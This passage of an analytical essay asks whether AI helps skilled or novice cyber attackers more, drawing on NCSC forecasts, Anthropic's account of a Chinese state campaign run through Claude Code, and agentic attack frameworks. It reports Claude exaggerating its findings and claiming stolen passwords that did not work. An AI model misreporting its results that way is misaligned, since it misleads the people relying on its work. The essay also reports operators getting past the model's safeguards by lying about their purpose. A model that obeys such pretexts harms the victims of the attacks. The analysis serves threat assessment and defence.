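One example from 2016 can't show how large the surplus is today, and many of those unused logins may have been worth very little. The argument also applies to professionals. The Uber attackers could already pay for technical help but ran out of time, so an agent that could work through the other logins would have been at least as useful to them as to a beginner. Sanabria believes that both groups are benefiting, and when he first wrote about the problem in 2023, he was more worried about the professional gangs.

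## Whether AI rewards the skill and resources attackers already have

Professional gangs and state hackers can use the same models as beginners, but they can get more out of them. A skilled operator can point an agent at the part of a network that matters and check whether the passwords it returns work, since models sometimes produce false results. Groups with programmers can build software that runs many agents at once and passes results between them. They can also pay for the computing power or steal it.

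Attackers with skill and resources also know what to do after a break-in. A ransomware gang already has people who negotiate with victims and launder the payments, and an intelligence agency has analysts who can use stolen documents. The low-skilled intruder who got into 14 companies with Claude and Codex left no proof that he earned anything from the data.

A skilled attacker with AI is more dangerous than a novice with AI, but this doesn't show that AI helps skilled attackers more, because they were more dangerous before AI too. Showing that would require evidence that AI's help grows with skill. AI might instead replace skill, as satellite navigation replaced much of what taxi drivers knew about streets. Earlier studies give mixed evidence. On criminal forums, people who could already program found chatbots most useful, while in RAND's trial the novices seemed to gain more.

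### The NCSC's forecasts

People who think AI favours sophisticated attackers often cite the NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources, so outsiders can't check all the evidence behind them.

The NCSC's January 2024 ratings are forecasts for two years ahead. They run from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone is a higher rating than "moderate uplift".

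| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, petty criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |
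| Spreading through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC called the most capable states "best placed" to use AI in advanced operations, although by a simple count of the ratings, AI helps novices most. Novices have the highest rating outright for research and phishing, and they tie for the highest in copying data out.

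These judgements are compatible because the ratings measure improvement, while "best placed" refers to who can reach the highest level. A state already good at phishing has little room to improve, whereas a novice can improve a great deal and still be far behind. This is why the NCSC added "from low base".

The row on spreading through the network matters more than its modest ratings suggest, because a novice who breaks into more networks but can't move beyond the first machine in each will seldom reach the valuable data. That novice can still sell the access to a gang, and the NCSC expected novices' improved ability to gain access to contribute to ransomware worldwide.

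The rest of the assessment does not fully match the table. The NCSC wrote that malware and exploit development would continue to depend on human expertise, so any limited gains there were "highly likely" to go to attackers who were already capable. But the table rates the gains from AI in the same work as moderate for novices and only minimal for organised criminals. The rating for novices may refer to simple malware and the text to advanced malware, but the NCSC did not explain the difference.

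The NCSC thought AI would favour states mainly because of data. It judged that AI could write malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good examples, and saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had large enough collections. It also allowed that expertise, money and data might matter less as better models spread. That caveat now looks right, because the strongest publicly known hacking models in late 2026 came from commercial AI companies, and attackers can use them without a malware collection.

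The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, kept the ranking but based it more on the ability to adapt models. It forecast that skilled groups able to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job) or build their own would highly likely get better at finding zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker has not yet fixed. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

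The NCSC again expected novices to get AI help mainly through services sold by skilled criminals, who would bypass the safeguards on AI models and on commercial security-testing tools. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and wrote that skilled people would still need to be involved.

That last forecast now looks much less certain, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help in the AI Security Institute's hardest test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". Skilled people may still be necessary, though, for advanced attacks on actively defended networks.

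A third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the projections to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, also covers 2028. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the NCSC thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by then. It considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. It also thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on that infrastructure by 2028.

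The first two judgements are about states, and ransomware is mostly a criminal business. None of them compares how much each group gains. A state can use AI routinely even if it only saves analysts some time, and the forecast is equally compatible with routine use by a hundred thousand petty criminals.

The choice of victim supports the case that AI helps sophisticated attackers more. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* takes its headline figure from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. If states already carry out most of the attacks that could cut off electricity or water, even a small improvement in their success rate could do more damage than a large improvement among novices.

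### A state operation run largely by AI

The best-known case of a state using AI to hack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

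The operators built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to standard security-testing software. They chose the targets, and Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data by its likely value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from research to attack and which data to take.

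Claude also exaggerated its findings, sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A beginner would have had more trouble spotting the false claims, although testing a password takes little expertise.

Sceptical security specialists responded quickly. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), they pointed to the small number of successes and the ordinary tools, and compared AI to hacking software that had been in use for years. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces defenders would need to look for the same attackers or check the account. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so a story about powerful AI attackers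 could help its business.

These objections weaken the claim that the campaign was a breakthrough, but they do little to weaken the narrower claim that AI let a few operators work on many targets at once. That would be a clear gain in throughput even if every technique was old. The 80 to 90% figure is harder to interpret, because an agent can send thousands of requests while a person makes one decision that may determine whether the operation succeeds.

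The campaign also can't show that sophisticated attackers gained more from AI than novices would have, because nobody gave a novice the same framework. Anthropic warned that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale.

Google's reports describe less dramatic use by states. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), by Google's threat intelligence group, found that government-backed hackers used the Gemini chatbot for research, translation and fixing code, but that it had not given them new abilities. Google thought AI helped skilled attackers much as existing hacking toolkits did, and helped less skilled ones learn and develop tools faster. Google could see only what attackers did with its own product, and the study was done before agents were in wide use.

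### What banned accounts reveal

In a 2026 study of accounts it had banned, Anthropic directly compared attackers of different skill levels. The least skilled used about 16 hacking techniques and the most skilled about 20. If the number of techniques measures ability, AI has left a surprisingly small gap between the two groups. Anthropic concluded that the system an attacker had built around the model was a better sign of danger.

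The count may treat a standard scan and the discovery of a new flaw in a bank's software as one technique each. It also omits whether the technique worked, who the victim was, and how much of the attack took place outside Claude. A skilled attacker might ask Claude for help with only the tedious parts. Nobody knows how many techniques the same people would have used without AI, either. If the least skilled would have used 2 and the most skilled 18, AI closed most of the gap, but if they would have used 14 and 18, it changed very little.

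Banned accounts also include only the people Anthropic catches, and the best attackers are probably better at avoiding notice.

If the system built around a model matters as much as Anthropic suggests, AI favours sophisticated attackers, because they have the engineers to build one. They keep that advantage only until someone publishes a system that works nearly as well.

### Artex, Cairn and the autumn 2026 attacks

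By autumn 2026 attackers could choose among several such systems, known as agentic attack frameworks. Their developers had mostly intended them for authorised security testing. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, written by three NCSC staff and published on 24 November, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Artex was getting the most attention and that the agency also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon.

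The rise seems to have been recent. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The phrase "a marked rise" doesn't give the size of the increase, though, and quiet attacks are harder to count than noisy ones.

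Criminals and state-sponsored groups both used Artex, according to an FBI warning that Martin describes. Attackers also reportedly used Artex to break into the European Commission in October. Cairn's known users include the card thieves in NorForge's research.

An attacker's affiliation is a poor guide to skill. Governments employ junior staff and hire contractors, and some of the North Korean IT workers in Anthropic's 2025 report apparently couldn't write basic code without Claude. Some criminals are excellent programmers. The victim's importance doesn't show how skilled the attacker is either, because an AI agent may get into a major institution through a password that someone forgot to change. The FBI's warning therefore shows that different kinds of organisation adopted Artex, but not that both experts and beginners did.

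The NCSC wrote that the tools used by agents in these frameworks provide "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already has. But it said the frameworks do provide "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale.

Most of those benefits are throughput uplift. The NCSC similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals. A framework saves labour for an attacker who already knows how to use a scanner, read the results and pick an exploit.

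A novice may have had the same scanner for years without knowing what to do with the results. When the framework chooses the tool, interprets the output and decides what to try next, it supplies the missing knowledge. The same software can therefore help a professional do more of the same work (throughput uplift) and help a beginner do things they couldn't do before (capability uplift). The NCSC's reference to the "typical" attacker does not establish how many people had the tools but lacked the knowledge to use them.

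Professionals may also have more to lose from using these tools. The frameworks are easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier. Spies who want to stay inside a network for a year would have good reason to avoid them, while a thief who needs only ten minutes might not care about being detected. The attacks that defenders noticed in autumn 2026 may therefore overrepresent careless attackers, and the most capable groups may have used AI in ways that nobody has yet detected.

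### Who can get the models

Access to AI also affects which attackers benefit, and AI companies partly control that access. They monitor for misuse, ban accounts and train models to refuse dangerous requests. If these measures added two days of work for every attacker, a hobbyist might give up, but a state team planning a year-long operation would barely notice. Safeguards can therefore prevent many attacks and still leave sophisticated attackers with a larger share of the remaining benefit.

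The Chinese operators in the 2025 campaign got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were and what the work was for, which took some planning but did not require a state's money. Safeguards slow novices down, but the low-skilled attacker who used Claude and Codex also got past most of them. Novices and experts may therefore differ less in their ability to evade safeguards than in their hacking skill.

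A company can withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Most novices then cannot use it, but an intelligence agency can try to steal access from an approved customer, or its government can pay for a model of its own. While the restriction lasts, it probably reduces the number of attacks and widens the gap between states and everyone else.

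Stolen access narrows that gap again. Software usually connects to a commercial model through an API, using a key that works like a password and charges the use to a customer's account. Criminals steal these keys and resell them. Martin reports that the NCSC blamed the rise in attacks largely on free-standing frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A novice who buys from a reseller needs money but doesn't need to know how to steal keys.

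The developer of an open-weight model can't ban an attacker who runs it on private machines, and has no record of what the attacker does with it. This appeals to states as well as criminals. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, had used malware in Ukraine that generated commands with an open-weight model. Anyone could use the model, but APT28 still had to get its malware onto Ukrainian machines.

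As open-weight models improve, people can download abilities that once required privileged access. States and other early users then have a head start, and its value depends on the target. An attacker with a better model may find a zero-day before the software's maker does, but the maker may have fixed the flaw by the time someone else gets an equally good model a year later. According to Martin, Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

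Many organisations install those fixes late or never, so latecomers will still have plenty to attack. The NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had fixes. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. Exclusive access to the best model adds little against targets like these, but it helps much more against a well-defended network, where the attacker may need a new flaw, the patience to stay hidden and someone who can tell whether the agent's discoveries are real.
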